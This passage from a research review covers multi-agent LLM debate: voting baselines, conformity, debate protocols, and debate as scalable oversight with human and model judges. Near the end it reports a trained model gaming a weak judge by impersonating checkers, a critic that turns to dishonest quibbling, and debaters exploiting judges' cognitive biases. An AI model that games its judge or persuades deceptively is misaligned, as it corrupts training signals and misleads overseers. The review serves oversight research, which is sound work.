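Ferreira and colleagues varied personas, temperatures and models, but not reasoning methods, so their results don't directly test DMAD. The persona tax might also apply to DMAD's prompts if a small model has trouble following an unfamiliar procedure, but a suitable procedure could make the problem easier.

The largest model in the study, Llama-4-Scout, was an exception to the persona results. With the most varied personas, its debates beat the nine-sample vote by 87% to 83% on 100 exam questions and by 91% to 89% on 100 common-sense questions, though they lost by two questions on GSM8K. These small differences are weak evidence, but they leave open whether stronger models can benefit from variety that small models can't use.

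No published experiment appears to have compared debate between agents with different reasoning methods to a vote using exactly the same amount of computation. The closest is the test of DMAD by Li and colleagues, in which DMAD produced nine answers and self-consistency, the voting method, produced five. DMAD's average score on text benchmarks was lower than self-consistency's with all five models, by 1.2 to 10.0 points. Because self-consistency used less computation, giving both methods the same amount would not have helped DMAD.

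On image benchmarks, DMAD beat the vote with all five models, by between 3.8 and 8.2 points. The unequal budgets do matter here, and so does the prompt. The vote used step-by-step answers, which were less accurate on average than plain answers with every model on these benchmarks. A vote among nine plain answers would be a fairer comparison.

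## What agents do when they read each other's answers

Debate and voting often end with nearly the same score. The agents may have either kept their first answers or corrected some mistakes and introduced about as many new ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers track each agent's answer from round to round and count how often a wrong answer becomes right and a right one becomes wrong.

### Counting changes in both directions

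Raw counts can mislead, because a group that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. Bao and colleagues therefore compare two rates:

correction ratio = (share of wrong answers that become right) / (share of right answers that become wrong)

A ratio above 1 means that agents are more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one, but accuracy can still fall. Suppose 80 of 100 agents are right. If 10% of those 80 switch to a wrong answer and 30% of the other 20 switch to the right one, the ratio is 3, but the group loses eight right answers and gains only six. If a share *a* of the answers is right at first, accuracy rises only when the ratio is above *a* / (1 − *a*), which is 4 in this example.

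On hard questions, accuracy can rise at a much lower ratio. In ordinary debates on AIME problems, Bao and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.85, yet the agents' accuracy rose from 27.7% in round two to 29.8% in round five, because they had more than twice as many wrong answers to correct as right ones to lose. On TruthfulQA the ratio was 4.31, but nearly 78% of the answers were already right, so accuracy hardly changed.

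### Giving up right answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) mixed three models of very different ability. On exam questions from MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. The members of each three-model team answered separately, then revised their answers twice after reading each other's solutions. The researchers ran each 100-question test five times. The table gives the accuracy of the team's vote before and after the debate.

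| Team | Common sense (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
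| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across the ten teams in the study, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every comparison on common-sense questions. Wynn and colleagues emphasise that debate lowered accuracy even when the stronger models were in the majority. Teams with two copies of GPT lost about two points at most, which could be chance. The evidence is much stronger for the team of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost seven or eight points on every benchmark. Three copies of Llama lost about four points without Mistral, so Mistral was not the only cause.

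Across all the debates, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The reverse was true in the larger study of 23 models by Ferreira and colleagues, so the direction depends on the models and questions. An agent was more likely to abandon a right answer the fewer other agents shared it. This looks like conformity, where agents adopt an answer because others hold it. But an agent that is alone with the right answer is probably facing a hard question and may have been guessing, so it might have changed its answer anyway.

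Wynn and colleagues then tried an incentive. Political scientists have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they can earn money for being right. The new prompts told each agent to maximise its total payoff, which was 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise. The agents gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often, so telling a model to value correctness evidently does not help it recognise the correct answer.

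### Stuck in a wrong majority

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles instead of exam questions, which give researchers little control over how hard a debate is or where it goes wrong. Each puzzle has between four and nine characters. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either, and the agents have to work out each character's role. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is truthful. The fourth character, Peter, makes a more complicated claim, and the puzzle includes a hint that there is exactly one spy. The solution is that Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy.

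Each agent first assigns a role to every character. The agents then discuss one character at a time, and each may revise the role it gave that character before they move on. At the end, they vote on each character's role separately, and GPT-5 breaks any ties. The default team had a strong, a middling and a weak model. The table shows how many puzzles they solved completely.

| Puzzles solved (%) | Four characters | Six characters | Eight characters |
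|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent, before debate | 35.3 | 27.1 | 22.7 |
| Average agent, after debate | 77.1 | 55.6 | 44.9 |
| Group vote, before debate | 17.3 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Group vote, after debate | 69.3 | 46.7 | 36.0 |

These are some of the largest gains in debate research. The first vote did worse than the average agent, presumably because the two weaker models often outvoted the strong one, which left plenty of room for improvement. The procedure also gave each agent many more turns to think. With eight characters, an agent spoke and reconsidered eight times after its first attempt. Wu, Li and Li did not test a single agent going through the characters one by one, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the other agents.

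The researchers varied six features of the debate, usually one at a time. Stronger teams did better at every level of difficulty, and larger puzzles were harder for all teams. Letting agents see each other's confidence, changing the order of discussion and going through the characters twice had no effect distinguishable from chance. Adding a fourth agent raised the share of correct roles by 6.6 percentage points, but the added agent was always the strongest model, so its ability may have mattered more than team size.

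Debates that began without a clear majority ended with 8.5 points more of the roles correct, after controlling for the other factors. Wu, Li and Li take this as a sign that early disagreement is productive. But these debates also ended in less agreement, so GPT-5 probably had to break more ties, and it may have been better at the puzzles than any agent on the team.

Agents that were right and in the majority before discussing a character stayed right more than 97% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that began in a wrong majority reached the right role in 34.4% of cases, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5-mini and only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

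Wu, Li and Li attribute these low rates to majority pressure. But these agents were already wrong themselves, so weak reasoning would produce the same rates. An agent that alone held the right answer kept it more often than an agent that alone held a wrong answer corrected it. So in these puzzles, lone agents tended to stick to their first answer, right or wrong.

### Opinions that hardly move

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents debate 50 questions with no right answer, taken from international surveys. One example is whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Each agent chose an answer and gave reasons, then the agents replied to one another's arguments. With each reply, an agent reported how far it agreed with the argument and stated its current answer. Some groups were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some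 combined three GPT-5.6 models, and some mixed Terra with two models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

Before each turn, the software gave the agent a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. Friendly agents had to look for common ground, and hostile ones had to avoid agreeing without a good reason. Agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies and 10–19% of hostile ones. In hostile exchanges between two agents, they leaned towards disagreement in 12.0% of replies when both were copies of Terra, compared with 43.7% when they came from different developers.

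In debates between two agents, the agents rarely changed their answers. They switched to another option in 4.1% of turns when both were copies of one model, 5.2% when they were models from one family, and 4.8% when they came from different families. By the end, between 92.2% and 96.6% of answers were the same as at the start. In one debate, Terra and Inkling gave the same answer, rejecting the statement about university education, but Terra criticized two of Inkling's reasons. Inkling accepted both criticisms and rewrote its reasons but kept its answer.

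As this example suggests, the low rates include many turns in which agents had nothing to argue about. With neutral instructions, agents strongly agreed with most of the arguments they read. By Qian's counts, after a peer disagreed, agents changed their main conclusion about 22% of the time when they were copies of one model, 18% within a family and 11% across families. Agents in mixed-family groups met disagreement more than twice as often as copies did but changed their conclusions half as often in response, so both made a similar number of changes. This explains how mixing families could affect what agents said without affecting how often they changed their conclusions.

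After a peer disagreed with them, agents that strongly agreed with the criticism changed their answer every time in the two groups of GPT models and 55% of the time in the mixed group, though each figure comes from 20 cases or fewer. In another test, Qian privately told one agent to oppose its peer's main conclusion. The share of peers leaning towards disagreement in their next reply rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

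### Why agents can seem both pliable and stubborn

Wynn and colleagues found agents that gave up right answers too easily, while Qian found agents that hardly changed their views. These results are compatible because a solution to a word problem can contain a step that seems to prove another agent wrong, and that agent may accept the step if it cannot check it. An opinion question has no such step, so an agent can concede a point about its reasons, as Inkling did, and still hold the same view.

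The prompts also differed. Wynn and colleagues showed each agent the other solutions "as additional advice" and asked for an updated answer, which encourages a change. Qian's agents replied to a single argument and stated where they stood, and the hostile instruction included a warning against agreeing too readily. The models were about two years apart, and the older ones were much weaker. No experiment has varied the task, the prompt and the model separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

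The two studies also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues highlight agents that are outnumbered, whereas Qian's rates cover every turn. If agents keep their answers when others agree and sometimes give way when others disagree, the same agents will look firmer averaged over every turn than they do in disagreements alone. Qian also notes that an answer can change simply because the model has to answer again.

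When designing a debate, how often agents change their minds matters less than whether they do so at the right times. Researchers have tried to improve this by controlling what each agent reads, making agents respond to particular arguments, and correcting the vote afterwards.

### Choosing whom each agent reads

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) present DEAR, a system that chooses which messages to show each agent individually. Nguyen and colleagues' filter instead selects the disagreeing messages for the whole group.

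1. Three agents answer separately and summarise their conclusions. The software measures how similar their conclusions and their reasoning are.
2. A small neural network uses these similarities to decide which of the other agents each agent will read.
3. A second network sets how random each agent's next answer will be.
4. The agents answer again. After the last round, a vote decides.

The two networks learn from practice questions with known answers, while the language models stay unchanged. In one example, a physics question gives an estimate containing the factor 1/(4π)⁶ and asks how many loops the corresponding diagram has. Each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so there are three. One agent answered three, and the other two answered six. DEAR gave the first agent nothing to read, so it never saw the majority's wrong answer, and let the other two read everything. One of them corrected itself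 in the next round, and the other did so one round later.

Wu, Song and colleagues measured conformity by counting how often an agent with the right answer switched to a wrong majority answer in the next round. With Qwen3-8B, this happened in 22.5–51.4% of cases in ordinary debate, depending on the benchmark, and in 12.5–18.3% with DEAR. Agents with a wrong answer also switched to a right majority answer more often with DEAR, so it did not simply make agents less likely to change their answers.

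| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics (%) | Tokens per problem | Other questions (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, three answers | 65.2 | 4,500 | 68.2 | 3,000 |
| Vote, 16 answers | 66.6 | 23,700 | 66.9 | 11,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3 | 33,500 | 65.5 | 24,300 |
| DMAD | 66.4 | 45,000 | 66.4 | 38,400 |
| DEAR | 72.3 | 10,900 | 73.7 | 7,600 |

DEAR beat a vote that used more tokens, which few forms of debate have done. Some of its lead may come from weak baselines. On MATH500, the 16-answer vote scored 75.8% in DEAR's tests, but self-consistency with the same model scored 81.6% in DynaDebate's tests, much closer to DEAR's 85.0%. DEAR also had training that the other methods in the table lacked, and part of its advantage depended on training with similar questions. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 83.5% on TruthfulQA after training on science questions and 76.0% after training on word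 problems, compared with 72.0% for ordinary debate.

### Advice for one agent at a time

In an ordinary debate, every agent sees the other answers, but none is assigned to find the mistake in a particular one. In TrueMAD, Bao and colleagues add a step before each revision in which every agent writes advice to every other agent about that agent's latest answer. The advice may support the answer, point out an error, fill a gap or ask a question. Each agent then reads the other answers and the advice it received, and decides for itself what to change.

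The table shows how the advice changed the accuracy of the final vote in their debates with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.6 | 52.9 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary debate with advice | 34.8 | 56.7 | 78.0 |
| DMAD | 29.6 | 56.1 | 77.3 |
| DMAD with advice | 34.4 | 60.3 | 80.5 |

Advice raised the correction ratio in every comparison. On AIME, the ratio rose from 0.85 to 1.96 in ordinary debate but only from 0.80 to 1.01 in DMAD.

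In TrueMAD, four agents write 12 pieces of advice before each of four revisions, which adds 48 model calls to the 20 answers. To check whether the extra calls alone explained the gains, Bao and colleagues also had the agents use them to write either general notes on the group's answers or three critiques each of their own work. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the agents were 2.6 points more accurate with TrueMAD than with the notes and 3.2 points more than with self-criticism. On AIME, the lead over self-criticism was two points, about as much as the scores varied between runs.

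A stronger prompt, which told agents to evaluate the other answers and offer support or counterarguments without addressing anyone in particular, improved ordinary debate by less than a point on average. Directing the criticism at a specific answer therefore seems to matter, but the researchers did not compare TrueMAD with a vote among 68 independent answers.

### Overruling the majority

Sometimes the right answer is still in the minority when a debate ends. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. The models ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Always siding with the minority would therefore give the wrong answer on most of the split questions, but a perfect rule for when to do so would raise overall accuracy from 74.3% to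 84.3%.

Minority Sentinel is a small classifier, not a language model, that looks for signs of a false consensus. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed sides, how much support each side's reasoning received and whether the minority kept introducing new arguments. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by rating the quality of the reasoning. The classifier overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. Without GPT-4o's ratings, the gain was 1.43 points.

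When GPT-4o read the debates and decided for itself, it recovered more right answers (70) but also overturned 94 correct votes, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters, the same problem that limits panels of judges. GPT-4o may also have been too willing to intervene. The classifier acted only when its estimated probability passed a high threshold, and a similar threshold might have helped GPT-4o.

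The size of the classifier's gain is uncertain. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they used to score the classifier. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points. The best results came from GSM8K, where all 11 reversals were correct. But the majority vote there scored only 70.8%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2% in tests by Wynn and colleagues. Either these word problems were unusually hard, or something went wrong with the debates or the grading, in which case the classifier may have been correcting the resulting errors.

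### Recognising an answer that came from another method

A better method is easy to recognise in Luchins's water-jar problems. Anyone shown that 28 − 3 is 25 can see at once that the subtraction works, even after long practice with another formula. But in competition mathematics and graduate science, checking an unfamiliar solution can be nearly as hard as finding one. A different reasoning method may therefore give one agent the right answer, but the others can still fail to recognise that it is right.

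To measure this, Bao and colleagues looked at rounds in which exactly one of the four agents was right and counted how often at least two were right in the next round.

| A lone right answer spread (%) | AIME | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 25.0 | 25.4 | 14.1 |
| DMAD | 40.4 | 36.0 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary debate with advice | 55.0 | 32.4 | 25.0 |
| DMAD with advice | 47.9 | 47.3 | 54.8 |

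When only one agent has the right answer, that answer spreads more often in DMAD than in ordinary debate on all three benchmarks. This may be because a solution by a new method is more persuasive than another attempt by the old one. The questions involved may also be easier for the agents in DMAD. In ordinary debate, all the agents use the same method, so a question that three of them get wrong is probably hard for them. In DMAD, the three may have failed because their assigned methods didn't suit the question, in which case they may find the answer easily on a second attempt.

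The results of Wu, Song and colleagues are more mixed. Agents with the right answer gave in to a wrong majority less often in DMAD than in ordinary debate on GSM8K (23.8% against 43.3%) and TruthfulQA (26.7% against 41.7%), but more often on MATH500 (70.8% against 51.4%) and the science questions of ARC-Challenge (55.0% against 22.5%). Different methods can also make a wrong majority more convincing, because two agents that reach the same answer in different ways seem to confirm each other, even if both misread the question.

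Whether agents settle on the right answer also depends on how often the wrong answers match. When two of the four agents started right, agents in ordinary debates ended right 93.4% of the time on AIME but only 54.7% of the time on GPQA. An AIME answer is a number, so two wrong agents rarely give the same one, and the two right answers stand out because they match. GPQA questions have four options, and wrong agents often choose the same one. The agents may therefore have succeeded on AIME by noticing which answers matched, without judging the reasoning.

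When at most one agent started out right, the agents could not find the right answer by looking for matching answers. In those cases, DMAD agents ended up right 9.1% of the time on AIME, 11.9% on GPQA and 13.8% on TruthfulQA. With advice, these rates rose to 14.4%, 21.0% and 23.3%. Some of these questions had no right initial answer for the agents to recognise.

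## Experiments in which a judge decides

In the digit game of Irving and colleagues, the two search programs could see the whole picture and the judge could not. In the first successful debates in words, the debaters likewise read a long text and argued about a question on it before a judge who could not read the text. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single debater argues for one answer without an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced that baseline and reported that judges did better after debates between skilled people than after consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then used language models as debaters. These debates helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

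The debaters in such tests can quote the hidden text, so part of the benefit may come from fetching evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to closed questions and images, among other tasks, and gave mixed results. Without hidden information, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In the TruthfulQA debates of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ability made no difference, presumably because a stronger debater also met a stronger opponent.

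### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem and the whole solution, and did not require either debater to defend an answer. In each pairing, a stronger model played both debaters and a weaker model from the same family judged.

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and decides whether it agrees.
3. Both argue for their positions in two rounds, speaking at the same time.
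4. The judge reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

Consultancy leaves out the critic. In a shorter version of the debate, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's first statement, and in the shortest version, only the solution.

The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. A program could check every answer, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

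They scored the judge by macro-F1, the plain average of two F1 scores, one for each kind of verdict:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For "correct" verdicts, precision (P) is the share of accepted solutions that are right, and recall (R) is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. For "incorrect" verdicts, P is the share of rejected solutions that are wrong, and R is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. If 60% of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%, because its F1 is 75% for "correct" verdicts and zero for "incorrect" verdicts.

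The table includes three mathematics pairings that the researchers added a little later, in *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026). In each row, the debaters' model comes first and the judge second.

| Judge's macro-F1 (%) | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash: puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5: puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
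| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B: code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B: code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B: code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B: mathematics | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B: mathematics | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B: mathematics | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three rows and made no real difference in the next two. The size of the gain depends on the prompt and the measure. With a simpler prompt for the judge, debate's lead on code with Qwen fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Measured by plain accuracy, the gains in the first three rows were 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Claude and 7.6 for Qwen.

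In those three pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that does not fit the proposed rule. Accepting a wrong solution is the kind of error that matters most if the judge's verdicts are used to train a model, because it rewards the model for being wrong.

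Nearly all the benefit came from one critique. In the successful pairings from the original study, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not it saw the later speeches. Elasky and colleagues also tried a second consultant on the code problems to check whether the critic helped merely by adding computation. They report that this did not close the gap.

The mathematics results look weaker when debate is compared with a judge who reads only the solution. Debate beat consultancy by more than six points for gpt-oss, but the judge did just as well without any arguments. Consultancy had led the judge to accept wrong answers, and debate avoided that harm. Compared with reading the solution alone, debate clearly helped in four of the eight rows.

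### Checking the critic or believing it

In the pairings that gained among the original five, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. For gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen models, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic.

The judges also differed in how often they worked through the problem themselves, which Elasky and colleagues checked in transcripts where the judge had reached the right verdict. The judges in the successful pairings did so in 91% to 100% of the full debates. The smaller gpt-oss model did so 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% after debate. With a critic present, it tended to summarise what each side had said.

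Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both puzzle pairings succeeded and two of the three code pairings failed, so the type of task could explain part of the difference, as could the models' general ability. The gpt-oss pair gained over consultancy on mathematics but not on code, so the outcome does not depend only on the models.

The judges may also have done little independent checking. In the successful pairings, the judge's score stayed within three points of the critic's, as it would if the judge simply adopted the critic's verdict. In the later post, the researchers report that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. They concede that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping". Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since a critic is more likely to be wrong on hard ones. But a judge can also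 write out pages of its own working and still reach the critic's verdict.

The critic in this experiment had no reason to mislead the judge. A commenter on the post objected that the procedure was closer to an elaborate grader than to an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. If the critic is honest and more able than the judge, one could skip the judge and take the critic's verdict. Scalable oversight needs a judge because the critic might not be honest, and a judge that follows a good critic this closely might also follow a bad one.

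### People as judges

Experiments in which each debater must defend an assigned side are more relevant to that worry. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology. One copy defended the true statement and the other defended the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words.

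To test whether debate could correct beliefs a judge already held, the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each judge picked one of the two statements, read a single debate, and picked again.

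Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, more than chance would easily explain, while in the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is the clearest result in favour of debate with human judges and no hidden text, but the 16-point gain is probably larger than the true effect. The percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 people, who happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

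Two more groups, who read a debate on their own before discussing it with others, give a steadier estimate of the effect of reading. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, though neither rise alone was statistically significant in the researchers' test. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% among 324 people, a total based on group sizes inferred from the percentages.

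So people got better, though they still chose the false statement four times in ten. Their confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. In the debate group and the first discussion group together, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the judges. Combining several people's answers also helped, and the accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. Discussing the debate after reading it brought no further improvement.

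Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different statement on the same topic, to see whether the correction carried over. These judges were right 58.4% of the time after the debate, about as often as the others, but there were too few of them to show that this was reliably better than guessing.

These debaters could argue as they liked but had not practised on human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people more often than not sided with a debater that exploited a cognitive bias, and few mentioned the bias when explaining their choice.

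### Models as judges

The same debates helped language-model judges much less. The table gives results for five of these judges, first with no instructions about what to believe and then with a system prompt that assigned each a true or false belief about the topic.

| Accuracy (%) | No assigned belief: before | After | Assigned belief: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
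| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: the gain for GPT-5.2 with no assigned belief, and the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with an assigned belief. Among three small open-weight models, Gemma-3-4B did worst, dropping from 72.3% to 47.5%.

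Without an assigned belief, all five models in the table were far more accurate than the people, before and after the debate, although the paper's title suggests that people are the better judges. Carro and colleagues think that the models had seen most of these facts in training, which would leave them little to learn from a debate. A model with an assigned belief must either keep playing its part or change its answer, and the researchers acknowledge that a model that sticks to a falsehood may only be following its instructions. A person who has the facts wrong does not already know them and is not playing a part.

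The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also have been unsuitable. Claude Sonnet 4 is fairly close in ability to the debaters, while Gemma-3-4B may be too weak to follow them. That would fit the 2024 results, in which debate did harm when the gap was very small or very large. Carro and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively, because they did not vary the gap by itself.

### Panels of judges

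Panels offer a more direct test of diversity. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven model judges and assigned true beliefs to some judges and false ones to the rest, so that one side had a majority of one. The judges read the debate, discussed it over three rounds and gave a final answer. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others drew on all five models in the table above, and each judge also had a persona with its own details, such as age and background.

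Judges in the minority often changed sides. The table shows how often they did so when they had been right and when they had been wrong.

| Minority judges who changed sides (%) | Had been right | Had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1 | 27.8 |

In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while in panels of different models they switched more often when they were wrong. Discussion therefore raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, and slightly lowered that of seven-copy panels, from 50.9% to 48.1%. With three judges, the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance.

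The result is encouraging, but diversity may not explain it. The mixed panels varied both models and personas, so it is unclear which mattered. They also contained different judges from the panels they were compared with. Claude Sonnet 4 was unusually hard to correct when assigned a belief. After a debate, only 8% of its judges with a false belief chose the true statement, compared with 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panels that included Gemini may therefore have improved because Gemini is easier to correct, regardless of the other judges. Testing panels made up entirely of Gemini, or entirely of GPT-4o, would have helped to settle this.

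Requiring three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Nearly all the harm occurred in panels where the majority had been right.

In *SLMJury* (2026), small models debated one another about a verdict. The two debates that mixed architectures under the standard token limit were both less accurate than their strongest member alone. A three-judge majority vote reached 89.6%, the same as the best single judge. Leading judges make many of the same mistakes, so a vote or a discussion may have little to correct.

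### Training against a critic

All these tests used models that had already been trained, whereas Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gains in judge accuracy from such training, using a text that the judge could not see. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text and let the trained model choose its own answer.

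Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a judge model to score another model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any judge makes mistakes, and after enough training the model learns to exploit them. Its scores then keep rising while its answers get worse, which is called reward hacking. A judge weaker than the model it scores is especially vulnerable to this.

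Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those on the AIME. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes out a solution and a final answer.
2. Bob, who is the same model with a different prompt, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes favour her, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25.
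4. Training adjusts the one model that plays both parts. The judge never changes.

The comparison runs did not include Bob. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only for measurement, except in one further run where they rewarded Alice for being right. That run gave a rough upper limit.

| | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Alice and the judge | 72.6 |
| Alice, Bob and the judge | 74.7 |
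| Alice rewarded for right answers | 77.3 |

Bob's presence recovered about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last. The two-point lead is small, and the paper's 99.87% probability that debate is better overstates the evidence for it. The researchers admit that the calculation is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. It also rests on only three runs without Bob and four with him.

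Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself. It declined as training continued without Bob but held steady with him. Someone training a model on questions that have no answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks and stop there, so a method that stays near its best accuracy is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

The judge's reliability tells the same story. Kenton and colleagues measured it by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

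MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is then 0.63. If Alice learns to be more convincing, so that the judge accepts 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.25, although the judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 73%. The coefficient fell steadily in the runs without Bob but stayed stable for much longer in the runs with him.

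In the transcripts, Alice learned, when trained without Bob, to add remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent, as though someone had already checked her work. She was doing this in about 90% of her solutions when training was less than a third complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When Alice trained with Bob, she did not use these tricks, although she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

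Bob was not always honest either. His usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he scored only when the judge ruled against Alice, and he soon stopped confirming them. He pointed out steps that she had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. A prompt that told him to attack eventually led to the same behaviour.

### The limit on critiques

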